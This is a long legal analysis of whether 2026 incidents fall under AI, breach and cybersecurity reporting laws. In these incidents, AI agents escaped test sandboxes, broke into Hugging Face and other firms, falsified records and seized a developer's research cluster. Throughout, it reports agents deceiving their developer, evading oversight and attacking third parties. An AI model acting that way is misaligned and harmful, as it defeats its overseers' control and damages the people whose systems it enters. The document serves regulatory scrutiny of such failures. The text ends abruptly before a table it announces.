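The opposing argument is reasonable. The legislature listed unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could occur, and these agents did both. The definition also covers risks from developing a model and using it internally, so OpenAI would not fully answer the argument by pointing out that such behaviour is far rarer with the safeguards around its public products.

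The statute requires an increase in risk but does not specify the baseline. The incident showed more risk than OpenAI seems to have assumed when it resumed testing in July, but it may not have shown more than an outside expert would already have expected from a persistent model that is good at hacking.

The event qualifies only if every element is met, so doubt about each one lowers the overall probability. Suppose a lawyer counts deception and subversion separately, which makes four elements, and thinks each is 70% likely to be met. If the four are independent, the chance that the event qualifies is about 24% (0.7⁴).

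### California's position and another possible reading

California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published on September 9. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta similarly wrote that none of the year's breakouts had clearly met the threshold in any of the three states. By then, an OpenAI agent was also known to have breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and Google's Gemini was known to have hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it.

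The state's conclusion is the more natural reading of the text, but the opposite one is defensible. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which the legislature's findings describe broadly. The findings mention informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and responding when dangerous capabilities appear, and they list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as concerns. A judge who gave these passages real weight could treat the false records and the escape as parts of one effort to get around OpenAI's oversight. New York's text has similar findings but no instruction to construe the law liberally, so the argument would be somewhat weaker there.

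The broader reading might fit the agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters better than the break-in itself, because the takeover was a direct attack on the developer's controls. If the agents used deception to get or keep that access, the deception would have served to subvert those controls. METR's investigation did not cover that period, so it cannot show whether they did.

In practice the state's view matters most, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Hugging Face could not ask a court to rule that OpenAI should have reported. A developer that is unsure whether an event qualifies can still report it, and SB 53 has no penalty for reporting one that doesn't.

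SB 53 might still apply to an escape that falls outside its incident definition. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and the escape could appear in one of these summaries. Their published safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, which an escape could reveal.

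This route depends heavily on how carefully a company assesses itself. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do them badly or skip them.

### Misconfigurations, harmless escapes and hidden actions

The definition produces some odd results for other containment failures. This table treats all three laws as if they were already in force.

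| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model finds an internet connection left open by mistake and breaks into real companies (Anthropic's July cases) | No | No injury, and no sign that the models deceived Anthropic |
| An agent gets online and does no damage (OpenAI, September 20) | No | No injury and no known deception |
| An agent hides its actions from a customer that is running it | No, unless it causes serious harm | The agent deceived the customer, not the developer |
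| An agent falsifies logs so that its developer's monitors miss a serious attack | Probably | Deception subverted monitoring, and the attack may show increased risk |

A pure misconfiguration can qualify as a critical safety incident only through the harm it causes. If a model with an open connection contributed to more than $1 billion in damage through an unsupervised cyberattack, the developer would have to report it regardless of who left the connection open. Below that level, a model could expose the private records of millions of people without creating a critical safety incident, though breach notification statutes might still apply. It is less clear whether an event would qualify if a misconfigured agent injured one person, because the laws do not define "loss of control". A developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it had connected to the internet by mistake.

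The state laws differ most from the severity ratings in how they treat a harmless escape. The September 20 event rated as high as the Hugging Face break-in on the barrier scale, but it does not qualify as an incident under the state laws because the agent hurt no one and, as far as anyone knows, did not hide what it was doing.

An incident that causes no harm has to be reported only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena mention a case that METR reported, in which a model was supposed to update a web app but instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. This was dishonest, but it reveals little about catastrophic risk, and the model deceived METR, not its developer. The requirement of increased risk is useful because it keeps an emergency agency from receiving reports of cases like this.

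Deception is hard to establish because it depends on what the agent believed. A company with poor monitoring is also less likely to notice deception and discover that it has something to report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this kind of information, and that the law should not require a company to have it already. New York and Illinois ease the problem slightly by requiring a report once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The developer can be less certain, but it still needs grounds for believing that every element is present.

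### Attempts to widen the law

New York nearly had a broader rule. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to report a "safety incident". Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that this included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face break-in would have fitted both examples, although lawyers could have argued over whether it suggested critical harm. The governor then negotiated an amendment that replaced this definition with California's and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

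California also had an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and SB 53. After the break-in, Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. Wiener has an obvious interest in defending it, but his complaint is fair to the extent that the narrower law failed to cover the first big incident of the kind its findings describe.

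OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked for changes, and was the first major AI company to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In an August 21 statement, it proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while the models are still being trained or evaluated. It defined such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

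The proposed wording would be a real improvement because it would cover the Hugging Face break-in and at least some of Anthropic's July cases without anyone having to prove deception or catastrophic risk. The word "could" suggests that it might also cover failed attempts. The request to cover unreleased models adds less than it seems to, because SB 53 already applies to a model once its training passes the computing threshold. The new parts are the duty to monitor and the lower bar for what counts as an incident.

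The wording also leaves out events entirely within the developer. When OpenAI's agents took over one of its own research clusters, no third party's security was involved. The agent that reached the internet on September 20 might not count either, because it only asked a chatbot questions. A hacked third party can often discover the attack and publicise it, as Hugging Face did. When an agent defeats only its developer's safeguards, outsiders may never hear of it, so a mandatory report would probably be more useful in those cases.

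*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about a technology that changes too fast for lawmakers to be confident about stricter rules. It calls the law a "critical first step" and advises California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also argues that early choices about how to sort through that information will shape the state's approach for years. Since the report was finished, one author has joined the California Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so they are well placed to judge the law but not entirely detached. By the report's standard, SB 53 did poorly in July, because most of the evidence about the break-in became public through voluntary disclosures.

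The three states differ in how easily they could fix this. California's emergency office can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own rules, but SB 53 gives it no general power to rewrite the incident definition. The state's technology department will recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and developer, but its remit does not include the definition of a critical safety incident. Widening the trigger in California therefore seems to require new legislation. New York's office has broader authority to make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to collect reports of harmless escapes, although a developer might argue that this went beyond the statute. In Illinois, the emergency agency can recommend changes to the act in its annual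 report.

No amendment seems to have solved the problem yet. On November 30, Fischer and Presta still described the definition as narrow.

### The case for a narrow definition

Defenders of these laws see their modest scope as a strength. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over concerns that it was too broad and did not focus properly on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology industry association. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom conceding that the bill "does a little, not enough".

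John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes a similar strategy, in which a state starts with structured transparency and builds the evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology. The California legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

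These are good arguments for light duties but weaker ones for such a narrow trigger. A state that wants evidence before it regulates needs reports of escapes that could have gone much worse. The reports are also easy to write, since the laws require little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Arnold and Llerena argue that lawmakers can reasonably cover more events when each report requires so little.

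A better argument for a narrow reporting rule is that minor failures are so common. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. Anthropic's search of its own records flagged millions of transcripts for closer review but found only four serious cases. If a law required a report every time an agent did something deceptive or uninstructed, the few serious cases would be very hard to find.

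## Testing the event against the EU AI Act

OpenAI notified the European Union of the Hugging Face break-in, although the US state laws probably did not require it to report the event. Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the notification. The Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident". Both use the same definition, but they apply to different companies, and the reports usually go to different authorities.

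### Article 55 and Article 73

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it happened. High-risk systems are broadly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices.

Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category meant for models about as capable as the most advanced ones available. Their providers must record what they learn about any serious incident and how it might be corrected, and must report this "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces the rules for these models. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not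 enforce it until August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Only Article 55 could realistically apply to an escape during internal testing. An agent attempting a hacking exercise is not a high-risk system under the Act, and nobody has put the test set-up on the market. Article 73 could apply if a high-risk product already in use exceeded its limits, for example an agent that a power company had bought to help run its grid.

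### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, applies when something goes wrong with an AI system and this "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
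- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike the state laws' fourth category, this definition does not depend on whether the agent deceived anyone. It requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused no known irreversible disruption. The company reported limited data access and no tampering with its public models, so the break-in could count as serious harm to property only on a generous reading.

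The words "directly or indirectly" describe how a harm came about, so they do little to make a small loss count as a serious one. They would matter if an agent leaked a hospital's passwords and a criminal later used them to shut down its intensive care unit. That incident could qualify even though the agent never touched the hospital's equipment, because the agent would have contributed indirectly to a serious harm.

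The fundamental-rights category is more likely to cover an intrusion with small losses, because it is the only one of the four without the word "serious". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that exposed a few people's private records might qualify if the exposure also infringed data protection law. A data breach does not by itself prove an infringement. The Commission's draft guidance also sets a high threshold for this category (Taylor Wessing, 2025), so a regulator that followed it would probably not count a minor leak.

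### The guidance and the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers the reporting duty for high-risk systems. It appeared in September 2025, nearly two months after the deadline in the Act. It can influence how people read Article 55 because the two articles share a definition, but it does not bind providers of general-purpose models. Only the EU's courts can give a final interpretation.

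The Commission published a separate reporting template for those models, which includes a category for cybersecurity breaches, according to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The template cannot add a fifth kind of harm to the Act, but it indicates what the AI Office expects to receive.

The category also appears in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary set of commitments that experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets reporting deadlines for at least five kinds of outcome. One of these, a "serious cybersecurity breach", is absent from Article 3(49) and includes cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights. Signatories agree to report if their model's involvement led to such a breach, directly or indirectly, or if they suspect with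 reasonable likelihood that it did.

The break-in fits this description well. The Code's glossary does not define "serious cybersecurity breach", but an intrusion into dozens of another company's servers is hard to call minor.

A company could still object that the Code cannot extend the Act. Under the same glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, and the Act defines "serious incident". On this view, the cybersecurity category only sets a deadline for breaches that also cause one of the four harms. This reading is possible but strained, since the category would then do little except shorten an existing deadline. Signatories are also asked to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

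The Code's legal force is limited in another way. Providers may rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, but Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Breaking a commitment in the Code therefore does not automatically breach the Act. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, and a signatory that ignored the reporting commitment would lose its easiest way of showing compliance.

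The Code does not require signatories to report a near miss by itself. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories do have to take near misses into account when they identify risks, and a sufficiently worrying one can oblige them to reassess their whole safety framework.

### Does an unreleased model count?

The AI Act is a product law, which makes it difficult to apply to the unreleased research model that most of the Hugging Face attackers ran on. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Act is built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that people still disagree about how the AI Office can use its powers over a model in testing.

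The Commission takes the broad view. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from the "development" of these models as well as from their release and use, and Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says a provider should report a serious incident caused by a model's development. A recital can guide a court but does not create a duty by itself.

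According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and then makes that system available or puts it into service. An exception for some models used purely for internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. An unreleased model that a company's staff used for everyday work could therefore count as placed on the market. The argument is weaker for a model that ran only in training and tests, because the company might never have put a system containing it into service.

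The main obstacle is the Act's research exemption. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers argue that it puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and this event was unplanned, which would weaken any argument by the Commission that an agent loose on the internet is operating in real-world conditions.

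The case for applying the Act to the Hugging Face attack may be stronger for the roughly 5% of attacking agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described only the stronger of its two models as "pre-release", which suggests that Sol was already public. If Sol was also available in the EU, the exemption would not cover it, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. Sol's small share does not rule out reporting, since the Code's only test is whether the provider's model was involved. OpenAI could reply that the attack would have happened without those agents, and METR's findings do not settle whether it would have.

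Switching off a model's safeguards for a test would not help a signatory either, because the Code's definition of a model covers versions with limited safeguards or none.

### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The first claim is easier to defend if the Code is taken into account. The Code commits signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which fairly clearly covers a signatory's model breaking into another company. Under the Act's four harms alone, the claim requires a broad reading of property or fundamental rights, and also either a broad view of unreleased models or the involvement of Sol.

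Hennis (2026) makes the doubters' case in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a consultancy's blog post from September 8. Hennis finds none of the four harms: no deaths, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no known infringement of fundamental-rights obligations and no serious damage to property. But Hennis assessed a different event, believing that OpenAI's report concerned the German wiki its agents had used as a message board. Ten days later, Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but not of the wiki incident.

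Hennis's reasoning is convincing for the wiki but weaker for Hugging Face, where the agents took private data. It still shows the problem with relying on Article 3(49) alone. Hennis also gives a plausible reason for a company to report when it is unsure, which is that under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so filing one is less risky.

The next table applies both tests to the year's events, based on public information. It sets aside the dispute over unreleased models.

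| Event | The Act's four harms | The Code's cybersecurity category |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Doubtful; private data is the best argument | Probably met |
| Anthropic's July cases | Doubtful, for the same reason | Probably met, since models broke into real companies |
| German wiki | Not met | Probably not met; no known break-in |
| OpenAI agent online, September 20 | Not met | Not met; a near miss at most |

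The table also suggests how Bastians and Herbosch could be right about future incidents. A developer that had not signed the Code could argue that a break-in with small losses caused none of the four harms and so was not a serious incident. A signatory could choose not to report an agent that escaped but did no damage. If the research exemption covers internal tests, a company that tested only unreleased models might not have to report even a destructive attack.

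### RubyGems and the reports OpenAI did not file

The RubyGems case shows how a company can apply the definition narrowly. In September, independent security researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about security flaws.

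A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Soares writes that the Act required OpenAI to submit one, which the spokesperson did not say. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

If OpenAI's account is correct, no report was due. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack. But an attempt that caused no harm would fall outside Article 3(49), and a failed attempt is not clearly a "breach" under the Code. OpenAI would have had to report only if the agents gained access or caused damage, and the two public accounts do not establish that they did.

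OpenAI reported its most serious known incident but neither of the other two, so Euractiv infers that it may be interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly. That seems a fair inference, but it is also possible that nobody at OpenAI considered the question in time, because the company tends to treat such behaviour as a research matter. On September 16, OpenAI announced an internal framework meant to speed up its reporting.

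A narrow reading meant that the AI Office learned less than it could have. The RubyGems activity took place in May, the same month an OpenAI team saw the first signs of trouble inside the company. If OpenAI knew about RubyGems at the time, a report then might have prompted questions about its sandboxes six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

### Requests for information, but no formal investigation

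Since August 2 the AI Office has been able to demand information, access and evaluate models, and require providers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. The Hugging Face break-in happened three weeks before these powers took effect, but the duty to report had already applied for almost a year.

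The Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 AI providers, including companies with no known escapes. It asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their own incidents. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin. The news agency dpa-AFX reported the demand for information on October 9 (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

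Accounts differ on whether this amounts to an investigation. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) stated that the EU "is investigating" both companies. That is accurate in the everyday sense, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings as of December 6. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly that month or in January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on December 6 that a spokesperson had replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

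If the Commission opens a formal case, it may not need to prove that anyone failed to report. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure, and OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The research exemption would be an obstacle to both arguments, so the case could also settle the dispute over whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models.

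Some of the AI Office's stronger powers would achieve little here. It cannot usefully recall a research model that was never on sale and that OpenAI has already deactivated. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made a similar point to Soares, noting that a provider can say it has shut down one model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could demand, such as restricting internet access until a provider fixes its safety problems.

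The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. GovAI points out that the EU regime does not require an independent investigation after an incident. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims for itself, including their evaluation results.

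## Testing the event against breach notification and cybersecurity law

After the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face had to work out whether breach laws required it to notify anyone, while OpenAI mostly did not have to. The state AI laws and the EU AI Act require the company behind the model to report, but older laws on data breaches and cyberattacks place that duty on whoever holds the data or runs the attacked system. An agent's victim may therefore have to report an incident when the agent's operator does not.

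Two of the five laws discussed here protect personal data. California's Civil Code section 1798.82 is a breach notification statute, a law that makes an organisation tell affected people, and often a regulator, that it has exposed their personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes a similar duty. The other three laws deal with attacks on computer systems, whether or not they hold personal data. These are the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers important services such as energy and health, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) disclosure rule for public companies, and the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), whose reporting duty has not yet started.

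### The duty stays with the victim

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed the consequences in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), published two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the break-in. The firm found that an organisation attacked by an AI agent has the same breach notification duties as any other victim, and that regulators will still examine its security.

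This makes sense for ordinary breaches. The company that holds the data knows whose it is and how to reach them, and requiring the intruder to report would achieve little. An AI company differs from an ordinary intruder because it has a known address, a legal department and records of the attack that its victim lacks. Thompson Coburn (2026), another law firm, notes that OpenAI and Hugging Face had to combine their information to understand the full event.

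The duty to notify can pass through several companies without reaching the agent's operator. In California, a business that stores data for someone else must tell the data's owner about a breach, and the owner must then tell the individuals (Data Protection Report, *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement*, 2025). If an agent breaks into a platform that stores a clinic's patient list, the platform tells the clinic and the clinic tells its patients, but the agent's operator does not have to notify anyone.

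One incident can also have several victims, each with its own laws to check. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI's agents used one of four outside accounts to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

A victim cannot report a breach it doesn't know about. Under the GDPR, a company's time to notify a regulator starts when it becomes aware of the breach. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in Anthropic's July cases, at least some affected organisations learned what had happened only when Anthropic told them, months after the earliest activity. Anthropic told them within days of starting its review, but breach law had not required it to do that review.

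The incident Anthropic found later is more troubling. In January 2026, one of its models read a person's private information on a third party's machine, and the company did not disclose this until September. If the machine's owner did not notice the intrusion, for months nobody had a duty under these laws to tell the person whose information was read.

Without a duty to notify its victims, an operator can also choose when and how to tell them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

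### California: "unauthorized person" and "employee or agent"

Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code, as published by FindLaw, applies when an "unauthorized person" has acquired a California resident's unencrypted personal information, or when the business reasonably believes that one has. An AI agent is not a legal person. The Code extends "person" to corporations but not to software, so a very literal reader might conclude that no person had acquired the data.

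That reading would also exclude copying by ordinary malware, which is not a person either, and a company can hardly skip its notices because a program did the copying. The more natural reading is that the operator acquired the data through its agent. OpenAI is a corporation, its machines ran the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had not authorised it to enter.

A data breach can happen without anyone stealing data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 446* (2025), gives the example of Blue Shield of California, a health insurer that deliberately shared website usage data with Google for advertising. For three years it also accidentally shared members' health information. The committee calls this a data breach, although Google had not broken into anything. A committee's comment does not bind a court, but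 it suggests that legislators were not thinking only of break-ins.

The word "acquired" may be harder to apply than "person". A human intruder can view a record without keeping a copy. For an AI agent, the difference between viewing and copying almost disappears, because whatever the agent reads goes into the model as input, and the operator often saves it in a log. When Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database in one of Anthropic's tests, any rows it displayed probably ended up in a transcript. The company could not see that transcript, so it would have had to rely on a reasonable belief about what the model had taken.

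The statute's narrow definition of personal information covers a name combined with certain sensitive details, such as a Social Security number or medical information, and a username or email address combined with a password. Hugging Face reported access to internal datasets and to credentials used by its services. A credential that one program uses to log in to another is not a resident's personal login, so access to it would not trigger the statute by itself. Access to the datasets might, depending on their contents.

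The statute also leaves a gap for photographs, which count as biometric data only if they are used or stored for facial recognition. OpenAI disclosed that agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms in 53 cases. Those uploads would not normally lead to notices in California, although an image of a named patient's medical record might.

The statute also exempts "good faith acquisition of personal information by an employee or agent" of the business. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of somebody authorised to act for another, such as an outside bookkeeper, and does not refer to AI agents. The exemption covers an agent only when it acts for the purposes of the business that holds the data. OpenAI's agents were not working for Hugging Face, so the exemption could not excuse the break-in even if a court accepted software as a legal agent.

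A company has a better argument when its own AI agent opens its own files. Suppose a retailer's coding agent, while trying to fix a bug, reads a customer table it had been told to leave alone. The retailer could say that the agent was a tool of its employees, who acquired the data in good faith for the company's purposes. A court might well accept this, since no outsider saw the data. But the good-faith exception does not apply if the information is then subject to further unauthorised disclosure. If the agent pasted the table onto a public website, as OpenAI's agents did with test answers on the German wiki, the retailer would have to notify its customers.

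### The GDPR depends less on the cause

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to that data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that this definition has never required a human perpetrator. It therefore makes no difference whether the agent got past a working barrier or one that had been left open, or whether it treated the data as real.

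The definition is wider than California's in two other ways. Access is enough, so the victim doesn't have to determine whether the agent acquired anything. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, which would include many of the images that OpenAI's agents uploaded.

The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify its regulator of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A processor, which handles data for a controller, must tell the controller about a breach.

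Commentators disagree about whether the attacker's identity matters to these decisions. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* argues that a victim can't decide whether an incident is reportable without knowing if the attacker was a criminal group, a state or a laboratory running a test, but may have to notify before it can find out. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the attacker's nature doesn't affect the duty to notify.

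The law firm is right about what counts as a breach, but the attacker's identity can affect how risky the breach is and therefore who must be notified. Stolen passport numbers are much more dangerous in the hands of a fraud gang than in a research company's logs, especially if the company can show that it has deleted them. If an operator quickly tells its victim what the agent took, some people might not need to be notified. California's statute, however, has no comparable exception for low-risk breaches.

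The EU may narrow the GDPR duty to report breaches. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that controllers notify regulators only of high-risk breaches, and that companies use a single portal for reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws. If the EU adopts this, regulators would no longer hear about many of the smaller exposures that an escaped agent might cause. In July 2026 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the existing rule as the law. The proposal is separate from the similarly named Digital Omnibus on AI, on which the EU reached political agreement in May 2026 and which postponed some of the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems.

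### NIS2: harm that could have happened

NIS2 works through national laws and covers mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, banking, health and cloud computing. They must report significant incidents, which are those that have caused, or are capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

Because NIS2 covers incidents "capable of causing" harm, it is much more useful for containment failures than a law that applies only after harm occurs. If an agent gained control of a hospital's scheduling system and did nothing with it, the hospital would probably have to report the event under NIS2, but the EU AI Act would not cover it.

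Motive does appear in the Commission's 2024 implementing rules for cloud providers and some other digital businesses, though nowhere else. The rules list several signs that an incident is significant, including successful unauthorised access that is "suspectedly malicious" and could severely disrupt the service. A victim that doesn't know who is attacking will naturally suspect malice. If the operator called early and explained that a test had gone wrong, the victim could argue that this sign no longer applied, though the incident might still be significant on other grounds.

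NIS2 does not list AI model development among the activities it covers, so many operators fall outside it. A developer that also runs a cloud service might be covered, but it would have to report only if the agent compromised its own data or services. Damage to outsiders would help show that the incident was significant, so NIS2 comes closer than the privacy laws to requiring the operator to report.

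### The SEC rule: "on or conducted through"

A US public company has to disclose a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form companies use to tell investors about important events. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule doesn't apply to privately held companies.

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" the company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. An attack that an escaped agent launches from its operator's servers arguably fits the first part of this definition, because it is "conducted through" the operator's systems. Nobody has to show that a person intended the attack, since the SEC explained when it adopted the rule in 2023 that accidental occurrences can count.

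The second part of the definition removes most of that coverage, because the endangered systems must also be the company's own. If a public company's agent broke into someone else's server without endangering the company's own systems, the company would not have had a cybersecurity incident under this definition. The server's owner would have had one, and would have to disclose it if the owner was a public company and the break-in was material.

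An operator also has to consider disclosure when an agent damages the operator's own systems while escaping. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, which would meet the definition of a cybersecurity incident at a public company. It is harder to say whether the incident would be material. Investors in an AI company might care a great deal that its agents had taken over some of its computers, even if the repairs were cheap, because the event casts doubt on the product. But the company is the first to judge materiality, and it has reasons to decide that the incident is not material.

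Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* advises companies to consider carefully when a breach caused by an autonomous AI system triggers SEC disclosure, state breach statutes and the GDPR. The SEC rule is the most flexible of these for the operator, but it exists to inform investors and may produce only a short filing that does little to help victims or other developers.

### CIRCIA: a rule still under review

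Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its reporting duty depends on a rule that CISA has to write. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still under review on November 10. The review could last until about December 30, since such reviews can take up to 90 days (Covington, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

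The text of the final rule is not public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says it is unclear how far CISA has changed its 2024 proposal. Many commenters had asked for a narrower rule, so any conclusion drawn from that proposal is provisional.

The 2024 proposal would have covered most larger companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology. A large AI developer could therefore have been covered, particularly if it sold software to the federal government. The blogger Goryachev's claim that the rule covers operators of critical infrastructure and not AI labs may be too simple.

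But CIRCIA applies to incidents that a covered organisation experiences. If an AI developer's agent attacked a power company, the power company would report the incident. The act also excludes events that only threatened to endanger a system, which rules out most near misses. Its exception for good-faith security testing would not help an AI developer, because it applies only when the system's owner has asked for the test.

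Mascellino reports that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. In the visa-form case, any federal duty to report would therefore have belonged to the State Department, which received the applications. The department said nobody had compromised its systems, so it may have had nothing to report.

Everyone else can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from public disclosure. In November the agency expanded its form, which now includes questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. A victim could describe an AI agent's break-in as hacking, but usually wouldn't know whether anyone had instructed the agent.

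### Four variants under five laws

The table shows who would have to report in four versions of a containment failure. "Victim" means the organisation whose system the agent entered. The table assumes that each law applies in the relevant place and that, except in the third version, the agent did no damage to its operator's own systems. The CIRCIA row follows the 2024 proposal, which is not yet in force.

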